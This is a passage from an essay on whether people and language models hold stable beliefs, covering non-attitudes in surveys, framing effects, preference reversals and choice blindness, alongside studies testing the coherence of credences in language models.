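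But the answers were not random. Smith says people can reach an opinion on something that doesn't exist by confusing it with something real, guessing what it is from its name, or picking an answer blindly to avoid looking ignorant. Guessing seems to be common. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, between 26% and 31% gave opinions. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people seem to have thought it was meant to curb inflation and supported it for that reason.

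Naming a politician or a party gives people more information to base an answer on. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* describes a poll in which people were told that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act. This time 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats agreeing with Clinton and Republicans disagreeing. Jonathan Jones reported a British version in *The Spectator*. With no party mentioned, Labour voters split almost evenly, 12% for repeal and 11% against. When told that the Conservatives wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. When told that Labour did, 19% were for it and 4% against.

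In another British survey, Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Interest made more difference when the interviewer had asked about it first, perhaps because people who have just said they follow politics feel they ought to have a view.

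### Real issues, unsteady answers

Nobody could have had a settled opinion about Bishop's act. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many people have no settled opinions about real issues either. His evidence came from a panel survey, which interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

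Gradual changes of mind would not explain this, because people's answers from 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as those from 1958 did. If their views had been drifting, the 1958 answers would have predicted better. Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. He called these random answers non-attitudes. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he supposed that a few people had genuinely changed their minds about those.

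The same people gave much steadier answers about which party they supported, and about subjects they had brought up unprompted elsewhere in the interview. This suggests that each person has real political opinions on a few issues and not on the rest.

### Fixed opinions, noisy questions

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalysed the panel and blamed nearly all the inconsistency on vague questions. Someone who favours giving some aid to some countries has a definite opinion, but may well answer yes one year and no another when asked only whether they support foreign aid.

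Suppose a person's answer in each survey is their true opinion *t*, which does not change, plus some noise:

*x*₁ = *t* + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *t* + *e*₂

If the noise is independent each time, the two answers have only *t* in common. Their covariance is therefore Var(*t*), the variance of true opinions across the population. If the noise also has the same variance in both surveys, the correlation between them is

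Var(*t*) ÷ [Var(*t*) + Var(*e*)]

which is the share of the variance in answers that is due to opinion. If opinions and noise each have a variance of 4, the correlation is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Now suppose each survey asks four questions about the same opinion and averages the answers. The noise partly cancels, so its variance falls to 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the correlation rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Nobody's opinion has become any firmer.

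Real surveys show a smaller rise. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) used a panel that asked Americans in 1972 and 1976 about taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The average correlation between the two years' answers was 0.43 for single questions and 0.61 for all four together, below the 0.75 that the formula predicts. This is probably partly because the four policies are different, so averaging also removes any settled opinion about only one of them. Some people will also have changed their minds in four years.

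Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged answers to many more questions and concluded, like Achen, that the instability comes from measurement error. But as Freeder and colleagues point out, averaging removes random noise whatever its source. If people's opinions themselves wavered from day to day around some average, asking more questions would steady the scores just as well.

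Low stability alone does not show which explanation is right. Two invented populations both match Converse's 13 in 20. In one, 30% of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin each time they are asked. In the other, everyone has a fixed opinion but gives an answer that doesn't match it about 23% of the time.

| Share who take the same side every time | Two surveys | Three surveys | Four surveys |
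|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have opinions, 70% toss a coin | 65% | 47.5% | 39% |
| Everyone has an opinion, 23% of answers are wrong | 65% | 47.5% | 36% |

Converse's three surveys are not enough to separate these populations, even if we look only at people who switched sides. His model predicts that anyone who changed sides between the first two surveys will answer at random in the third. Independent errors would also make that person's third answer equally likely to match either of the first two. So we would expect the same result from both populations, at least when we only count sides.

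Surveying the same people four times can distinguish the two explanations, but only weakly. Freeder and colleagues cite work by Hill and Kriesi on four-survey panels that fits Converse's view better than Achen's. They themselves compared different kinds of people, since nearly everyone should give unsteady answers if vague questions were the cause. Achen had found little difference between groups, but Freeder and colleagues found a large one between people who knew where the presidential candidates stood and people who didn't. The correlation between answers in the two years was 0.88 among those who correctly placed the candidates on all four issues both times, and 0.36 among those who got none right, even after averaging the four questions.

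Part of that gap could arise because the first group had more extreme views, which increases Var(*t*) and raises the correlation even if the noise is the same. But the result held up with other measures of stability. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. In contrast, *Static stability and evolving constraint* finds stable preferences among people at every level of political sophistication, in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

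Bad questions seem to account for some of the instability in people's answers, and missing opinions for much of the rest. A steady answer doesn't prove that someone has an opinion, since a person who knows their party's position can repeat it every time.

### Whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, people average whichever reasons come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. Zaller and Feldman reject both the idea that people answer at random and the idea that they have one true underlying attitude. Their theory closely resembles the memory-sampling accounts of probability judgment in the Linda section.

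Their best example is a teacher who told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more because the country faced a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted the government to spend less because it was too big, and did not mention schools. Each answer came from something the teacher apparently believed.

Suppose someone has six reasons for a policy and four against, and answers from whichever comes to mind first. They will say yes 60% of the time. Their answers in two surveys will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though their reasons have not changed.

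To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked people what they were thinking. Roughly 75% of those who had to discuss the issue before answering showed some sign of conflict. When people explained themselves after answering, their remarks agreed closely with their answers (a correlation of about 0.70), though people may invent reasons for an answer they have already given. When they gave their thoughts first, the correlation was about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of this difference to errors in recording the answers.

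The theory explains why earlier questions affect later ones. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing if they had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness. The theory is worse at explaining convictions that are hard to shift, which Zaller later acknowledged his model had overlooked.

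### Surveying a language model

Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, each in a new conversation with no record of its earlier answers, which pollsters can't do with people. But exact repetition is a poor test of opinion, because a model set to always choose the most likely token should give the same answer each time, even to a question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act. The tester has to vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

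Even then, averaging can mislead. On the two Linda-style problems where swapping the options reversed Jev's answers, its average over both orders would be exactly 50% however often researchers repeated the test. Someone who saw only the average might mistake this for a steady credence of 50%. The measurement formula assumes that noise is independent from one answer to the next, but a habit of favouring one position biases every answer toward that position. Option order sometimes sways people in telephone surveys too, so a fair comparison would vary the order for both people and models.

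Researchers could easily repeat Bishop's experiment on models. The original act is now too well known, so they should invent a new one and ask about it with and without a "no opinion" option. A model that took sides a third of the time without the option and a tenth of the time with it would do about as well as the people Bishop surveyed in Cincinnati.

The survey should also mix factual questions with value questions, such as whether the government should build more housing. If a model's answers were steady on the facts but changed on housing whenever the question changed slightly, it would be fair to conclude that the model, like Converse's voters, had no opinion on housing, not that it had no beliefs. Unstable survey answers often come from people with no opinion to report, so they do little to support the parity argument.

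### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player silently picks something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models be the player who picks. They gave each model ten numbers, or ten named things, and told it to choose one secretly and stick to it. After each yes-or-no question, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had picked. The game continued in the original conversation, so the model never saw that exchange.

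Depending on the model, the named target changed on 17% to 100% of turns in the number game, and on 11% to 38% of turns when the targets were named things. Nearly every game included at least one change. Reasoning in writing before answering did not reliably help models keep the same target. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns, yet the researchers found no contradictions in its answers to the other player. A model could change from "Arctic bear" to "panda" without contradicting itself if all its answers so far were true of both. All the models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

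Most people would surely pass this test, though Luo and colleagues did not try it on people, because someone who picks an owl remembers it. A model can't write its choice in the conversation without revealing it. It could in principle keep the choice in its internal activity, because it can use the activity it computed for earlier parts of the conversation. Training can apparently encourage something like this. After Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model to keep giving the same reply about its target, it changed its reply on 14% of turns instead of 37%, although it still contradicted itself in every game. The simplest remedy is to include the chosen target in the text the model reads.

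People pass the game because they have a private memory, which matters little for belief. Someone with severe amnesia would fail unless they could keep a private note, and the note would not give them any new beliefs about owls. A player who cheats by switching from the owl to a penguin halfway through also fails, despite knowing that they switched. The game tests whether a player keeps to an arbitrary choice, which is closer to keeping a resolution than to holding a belief. A model can therefore change its target on every turn while always believing that pandas are black and white.

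The test is still relevant to one belief, the model's belief about what it picked. If the model never picked anything, "What did you pick?" is a question about something that doesn't exist, like Bishop's question about the act. The model answers anyway, but the researchers' question doesn't offer "I haven't picked one" as an option. A useful follow-up would add that option and measure how often models choose it.

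### When an improvised answer expresses a belief

People improvise most of their answers, and many of these plainly express beliefs. Hardly anyone has considered whether there are more than ten pianos in Belgium. If asked, one person might think of music schools, another of hotel bars, and a third of an aunt in Ghent who gives lessons. All of them will say yes, because what they already believe settles the question, whichever part of it comes to mind. It is natural to say they believed it all along, though a representationalist might prefer to say they formed the belief when asked, from other beliefs they had already stored.

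The teacher's answers fail this test. The teacher gave one answer after thinking about schools and the other after thinking about the size of government. The teacher believed that schools needed money and that government was too big, but had no settled belief about whether spending should rise. Some cases will be borderline, because someone whose reasons nearly all favor one answer will nearly always give it.

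The Labour voters' answers depended on which party they had just heard about, so they expressed a belief about whom to trust but none about the act. A libertarian who wants to repeal every federal law is a harder case, because he would favour repealing this one whenever and however the interviewer asked. Smith considers a similar case, a staunch conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is, and suggests that this may be only an attitude towards government or spending. That seems too strict, because the libertarian's view of the act follows from a general belief as easily as the answer about pianos does. He also believes, falsely, that the act exists.

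A researcher could apply the same test to a model by having it reason to an answer many times, starting from different considerations and with the options in different orders. If it nearly always reached the same answer, that answer would express a belief even if the model had not stored it beforehand. If its answer depended on the starting point, the model would be in the same position as the teacher. The teacher could still think about schools and the size of government together, reach a view, and keep it. A model can do that within a conversation, but it will usually have to start again in the next one.

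## The disease problem: answers that change with the wording

The teacher's answer changed because different considerations came to mind. People's answers can also change with the wording, even when the options are exactly the same. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about the lives each programme would save, and another group of 155 read about the deaths that would occur under each.

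| | Lives-saved wording | Deaths wording |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 400 people will die (22% chose this) |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Anyone the programme does not save will die, so saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, and the two certain programmes have the same outcome. The two gambles are also the same, because saving all 600 means that nobody dies, saving nobody means that 600 die, and the probabilities match. Someone can reasonably prefer either the certainty or the gamble, but that preference should not depend on which column they read. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

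This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by describing the same options in different words. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that it happens because people tend to avoid risks when thinking about gains and take them when thinking about losses. They saw the same shift among university faculty and physicians. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, report framing effects even in people who are good with numbers and inclined to reflect.

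The effect usually replicates, though it tends to be smaller than in 1981. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) cites a project in which 36 teams repeated the experiment and found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. *Replicating the "Asian Disease" Framing Paradigm During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic*, an international survey of 88,181 people in spring 2020, found a larger effect than usual. But when Gaines asked 1,000 Americans that autumn about relaxing pandemic restrictions, the gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Gaines's lives-saved version used the phrase "200 of those 600 people", which may have made the arithmetic easier to see. That can't be the whole explanation, because the deaths version, which lacked the phrase, departed most from the original results.

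### Do people read the two versions as equivalent?

The proof assumes that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. David Mandel argued that people take it to mean at least 200, and take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the first version describes a better outcome for the certain programme. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the versions fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but he had only about 38 people per version, so a fall of that size could easily be luck. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect when the wording included "exactly".

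The original wording is also lopsided, because it gives both possible results of the gamble but only the survivors or only the dead for the certain programme. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) compared 81 variants and found that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on what the descriptions include. A follow-up with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, confirmed that mismatched descriptions cause part of the effect, but some of it remained even when every option mentioned both the survivors and the dead.

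Another defence is that people need not choose the same option each time, even though the options are equivalent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that preferences can have gaps. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price. Such a gap is different from exact indifference. If a person were exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar of salary would decide it, but someone who is torn between them will usually still be torn after the extra dollar. When a person's values don't settle a choice, either option is acceptable, so it isn't a mistake if the wording tips them towards one.

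Kahneman and Tversky later wrote that people who see their own conflicting answers wish to be consistent, but they gave no figures. McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions of the disease problem. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 71% chose the certain programme in the lives-saved version and 55% in the deaths version. About 20% of them showed the framing effect, and they rated their own inconsistency 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). Arguments for and against consistency hardly changed anyone's rating. In an older study by Deborah Frisch, between 47% and 69% of the people who showed the effect agreed that they should have treated the versions alike. People who show the effect are therefore divided on whether it is a mistake, whereas none of the physicians who saw their mistakes about the conjunction rule defended them.

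### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can be inconsistent even when the options are not reworded. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people offered a fairly safe bet and a long shot often choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal.

To find out what a bet is worth to someone, experimenters commonly give them the bet and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenters then draw a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they keep the bet and play it. This gives people a reason to state their true value, because someone who values a bet at $9 but asks for $11 would miss a $10 offer they would have been glad to take.

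In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott varied the method to see whether the reversals would go away. The reversals persisted, as Collins and James (2015) note. A later experiment by James Cox and Grether reduced them by having people value the bets in a market with other participants instead of on their own.

These preferences look exploitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safe bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and the long shot a 30% chance of $30, so that both are worth $9 on average. Someone prefers the safe bet but values it at $8 and the long shot at $11. A trader who owns both bets can then do the following:

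1. Sell them the long shot for $11.
2. Let them swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer.
3. Buy the safe bet back for $8.

The trader has both bets again, and the other person has lost $3 and gained nothing. In principle the trader could repeat this until the other person ran out of money, which is why economists call it a money pump. In practice it would probably stop early, because it only works on someone who doesn't notice that they keep losing and who will pay as much for a bet as they would demand to sell it, which people are often reluctant to do.

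Tversky and Kahneman found a more realistic way to make people choose a worse deal. They gave 150 people two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss (73% chose this) | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
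| Risky gain and sure loss (3% chose this) | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular combination is $10 better in both columns. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose it. People made a similar pattern of mistakes in the separate decisions when the payments were real, so a lack of effort alone does not explain the mistakes.

### Does being exploitable rule out belief?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are exploitable because of how they work, and that this may prevent them from having beliefs at all. He starts from the fact that a model answers by choosing likely words. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and a model's probabilities for possible answers are divided among three views.

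| | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view obeys the rules of probability. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will put A at 30% and B at 40%, following the first view. But it will put "A or B" at 30%, because the other two views agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. If it bets on these answers, it will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A happens, and $40 for one that pays $100 if B happens. It will also sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if either happens. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Someone who took a weighted average of the three views would answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are consistent.

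The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model gives weight 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a total weight of 0.6. If it will pay a small fee for each swap, it can keep trading A for C, C for B, and B for A indefinitely.

Goldstein thinks this kind of incoherence will be common in any system that predicts text, because training rewards spreading probability over many possible continuations. This seems too strong. A model could do the averaging internally and then put nearly all its probability on "21%" as the next words, just as it can put nearly all of it on "4" after "2 + 2 =". Goldstein considers a similar objection and replies that training pushes against concentrating probability in this way, though experiments would have to show how strongly. Goldstein also accepts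 that a model can avoid the problem within one conversation.

Most theories of belief require at least some coherence, but people fall short of it too, so Goldstein needs to distinguish their failures from a model's. On Goldstein's account, people generally do what their beliefs and desires recommend, apart from random slips and particular biases that psychologists can identify. A model's behaviour, on this account, is better explained by its token probabilities, and any beliefs and desires it had would add nothing to that explanation.

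It isn't clear that this exempts people. Taken at face value, their preference reversals are circular too. Goldstein notes that even prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky designed to fit people's actual choices, does not allow that. And someone who knew the state of every nerve cell in a person's brain could perhaps explain their behaviour without mentioning beliefs. We would still attribute beliefs to the person, partly because nobody can use the nerve cells to predict whether they will bring an umbrella. Explaining a model's answers by its token probabilities has a similar drawback, because an observer has to run the model to learn those probabilities. We can test whether a description in terms of beliefs predicts the model's answers. Goldstein suggests that behaving coherently as often as people do might be enough for belief, at least according to dispositionalists.

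### Wanting and believing

The disease problem and the experiments on preference reversals mostly show inconsistent preferences. The researchers told participants the probabilities. Someone can believe that the gamble in both versions of the disease problem has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but feel differently about taking it. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether people's credences are coherent, and on their own they don't support the parity argument against a test of coherent belief. Goldstein's tickets on A and B, by contrast, exploit inconsistent credences.

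Wording can affect beliefs too. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated how lean minced beef was compared with other beef on sale. Participants rated it leaner when the label read "85% lean" than when it read "15% fat", and 45% of them gave the two descriptions different ratings. They may have been making a sensible inference. People tend to call a glass half empty if it was full before, and to describe a strong research team by its successes. Likewise, someone who mentions the fat in their beef may well think it is fattier than usual.

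In a study that supports this explanation, people valued a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than that he "missed 60%", but the difference was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball. They presumably already knew what share of shots a typical player makes, and did not have to guess it from the wording. The same experts showed the usual effect on a medical question. So when a belief changes with the wording, a tester has to check whether the wording gave evidence.

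Both problems arise in tests of models. If a model assigns an event a 40% probability but turns down a bet that would be favourable at that probability, it may have no stable credence, or it may have one but tend to refuse bets. To tell which, a tester needs many decisions that depend on the same credence in known ways.

### One credence behind sixteen answers

Early studies of GPT-3 and its successors found that framing a question differently could lead the models to make contradictory choices. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the older models GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. On opinion questions, they chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they compared two items, their answers depended on the order of the items 30% to 66% of the time.

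Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 study used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its 500 kidney cases came from real patients in an American health survey. The Werewolf cases came from games between leading models, and the question was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third set, the model had to predict which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

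For each case, three of the 16 questions asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions in matched groups of three, such as these:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
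- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.

If the model's credence is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. The average loss is 2*p* from not screening and 1 − *p* from screening, so screening is also better when *p* is above 1/3. Anyone who cares only about the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three. The remaining groups used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

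Smolin and Wilder assumed that once the inferred credence *z* for a case is fixed, any remaining errors in the 16 answers are independent, as in the accounts of survey answers above. They gave each yes-or-no question a threshold *t* and a sharpness *b*. The odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the odds that the model says yes are

(odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)ᵇ

A threshold of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1/2. A model credence of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, so the ratio is 2. With a sharpness of 1, the odds of a yes are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With a sharpness of 5, they are 32 to 1, or 97%. A high sharpness means the model nearly always answers yes above its threshold and no below it. The threshold is whatever best fits the model's decisions, so it can differ from the one in the instructions.

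Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, these predictions usually accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models had less sharp thresholds. Adding a second hidden number for each case, which might have captured something like how much a patient would benefit from screening, made almost no difference.

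They also tested their predictions on a kind of question or a subject that they had left out of the fitting. For example, they used the kidney and social science cases to work out how a model turns credences into decisions, then applied the result to Werewolf. The predictions stayed very accurate for the strongest models but got considerably worse for the weaker ones.

In weaker models, the framing effect was often a higher credence threshold for accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three wordings. Smolin and Wilder note that avoiding bets could be risk aversion. They think even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these models are inconsistent in turning those degrees of belief into decisions. Much the same explanation applies to people in the disease problem, who know the probabilities but treat the options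 differently when the wording changes.

A strong model can also report its credence fairly well. Smolin and Wilder measured how much better than guessing they could predict from the stated number alone, and compared that with predictions from all the other answers. Guessing puts 50% of pairs of cases in the right order. If the other answers put 90% in the right order and the stated number put 87%, the number would capture 37 of the 40 points of improvement, or about 93%. The actual figure was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones, whose stated confidence often didn't match what they did.

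These results make it harder to argue that exploitable systems have no beliefs, because a single credence predicts the best models' decisions well, and an observer can infer that credence without knowing the models' token probabilities. The results do not refute Goldstein, since a bookmaker can profit from a small discrepancy in answers that are otherwise very predictable.

A model's credence sometimes depends on how it reasons about the case. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Like the teacher, these models could reach different views by starting from different considerations. Reasoning from a different run still helped to predict a model's decisions,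 so the conclusions were not arbitrary.

### Could people take the same test?

Smolin and Wilder did not test people, so nobody knows what scores people would get on these 16 questions. Asking one person all 16 questions about each of 500 patients would require 8,000 answers, which would take about 133 hours at a minute each. A more practical version might use 40 patients and spread the 640 questions over several weeks.

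The bigger difficulty is that people remember their answers. Each model answered without seeing its other answers, but a doctor who has just put a patient's risk at 20% will remember this when offered a bet on the same patient. To prevent that, researchers would have to ask the questions about each case days apart and mix them with many others. They would also need to fit thresholds separately for each person, because pooling cautious and bold people would make both look incoherent. The participants would need to know something about the subject, since someone with no idea about kidney disease may have no credence to measure.

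People would probably show framing effects on such a test, as they do elsewhere. It is much less clear whether a single credence would predict their decisions better or worse than it predicts GPT-5.6 Terra's. This study can show that some models are more coherent than others, but we won't know whether any of them is as coherent as a person until someone runs the experiment on people.

### Predictable, but a believer?

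Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. In a separate blog post, Wilder agrees that predictability alone is not enough. He says the predictions must come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational, with suitable beliefs and aims, which rules out a thermometer for the reason Dennett gave.

It less clearly rules out a kidney-risk calculator. Suppose a spreadsheet estimates each patient's risk from their age, weight and blood pressure, then compares the estimate with whatever threshold the question implies. That one number would perfectly predict all its decisions about the patient. Few people would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill, and an interpretationist can reply that its formula explains everything it does more simply than a belief would. No formula that simple explains a language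 model that reads the patient's description in ordinary English, then does equally well with a game of Werewolf.

Dispositionalists may still be cautious. A doctor who believes that a patient has kidney disease orders a test, warns the patient about ibuprofen, asks about swollen ankles at the next visit, and is surprised if the test results come back normal. Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions, and say longer tasks should come next.

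## Choice blindness: people who defend answers they never gave

Someone whose answer depends on the wording should at least know which answer they gave. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to check. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. With three of the pairs, they did the following:

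1. The experimenter held up two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each.
2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid over the hidden copy of the rejected face, covering the chosen one with his sleeve.
4. The participant picked up the photograph and explained why they had chosen it.

The experimenter fumbled the trick with two people, which left 354 switches. Participants objected to only 46 of them (13%) at the time. The total rises to at most 26% after adding every switch they picked out in a later interview, even when they also picked out pairs that had not been switched. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more switches, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

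Participants also explained three of their real choices. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for real choices and which were for switched ones found the two kinds equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some explanations of switched choices fitted only the face the participant hadn't chosen, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the switched photo looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. They also suggest that people may make up the reasons for their real choices, but the similarity of the explanations doesn't show this, since made-up reasons can be as detailed as true ones.

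### Reversing a moral opinion

A preference between two strangers' faces is a minor matter of taste, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated statements of general principles and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should forbid mass surveillance of email.

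Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that the government should permit it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

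Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, even counting those who mentioned a suspicion only afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

### Weak preferences, politeness and silence

One explanation is that people did not care much. The researchers had roughly matched the faces for attractiveness, so many of the choices were probably close. In the moral survey, people were more likely to catch a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed, which fits this explanation. But they missed 31% of reversals of their most extreme ratings, 1 and 9. Extreme ratings don't prove that people had settled opinions, though, since people also take sides on laws that do not exist.

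Participants may also have been too polite to contradict the experimenter. Hall and colleagues made objecting easy, because participants could say they had misread the form, and most who noticed a reversal assumed they had done so. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a test with no experimenter present. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better of two AI-written responses 20 times, and sometimes had to justify their choice. Four times, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 9% of these swaps. One person who had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the accuracy of a response that called Lucifer a planet. But preferences were probably weak here too, because participants agreed with earlier raters of the same responses only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

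The most serious objection is that people notice and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people judge on a computer which of two photographs had scored higher in a competition. The computer switched eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out most of the others from a sheet of all the pairs, bringing the total to 92%. They rarely picked a pair that had not been switched. Of the ten people who had reported nothing during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

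Someone who picks out a switch later may not have noticed it at the time. A person who remembers preferring the lighthouse and having to explain the harbour could work out afterwards what had happened. So Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they widened more for switched pictures than for real choices, even when the participant did not report a switch. A second experiment, with faces, gave similar results.

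Many people in these experiments evidently did notice. This is less clear for the 2005 study, because the newer design had more switches, used no sleight of hand, and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before speaking. In 2005, 84% of those who reported noticing nothing told the interviewer that they would have spotted a switch. Many were astonished to learn that they had missed three, a reaction they would have had to fake if they had noticed and kept quiet.

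### No opinion, a hidden one, or a new one

Someone who really doesn't notice the switch and defends the reversed answer may have had no opinion on the subject, or may have had one and failed to consult it. Defending the reversed answer may also have given them a new opinion.

A researcher could try to tell these possibilities apart by asking the question again later, without mentioning the false answer. People with no opinion should answer more or less at random, people whose opinion survived should give their original answer, and people with a new opinion should give the false one. The test is imperfect because someone with no opinion might repeat the false answer to be consistent.

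There is evidence that people's original opinions survive when their answers are altered. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that most people who accepted an altered rating could still reproduce their original one. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the change, so their original opinions seem to have still had some effect.

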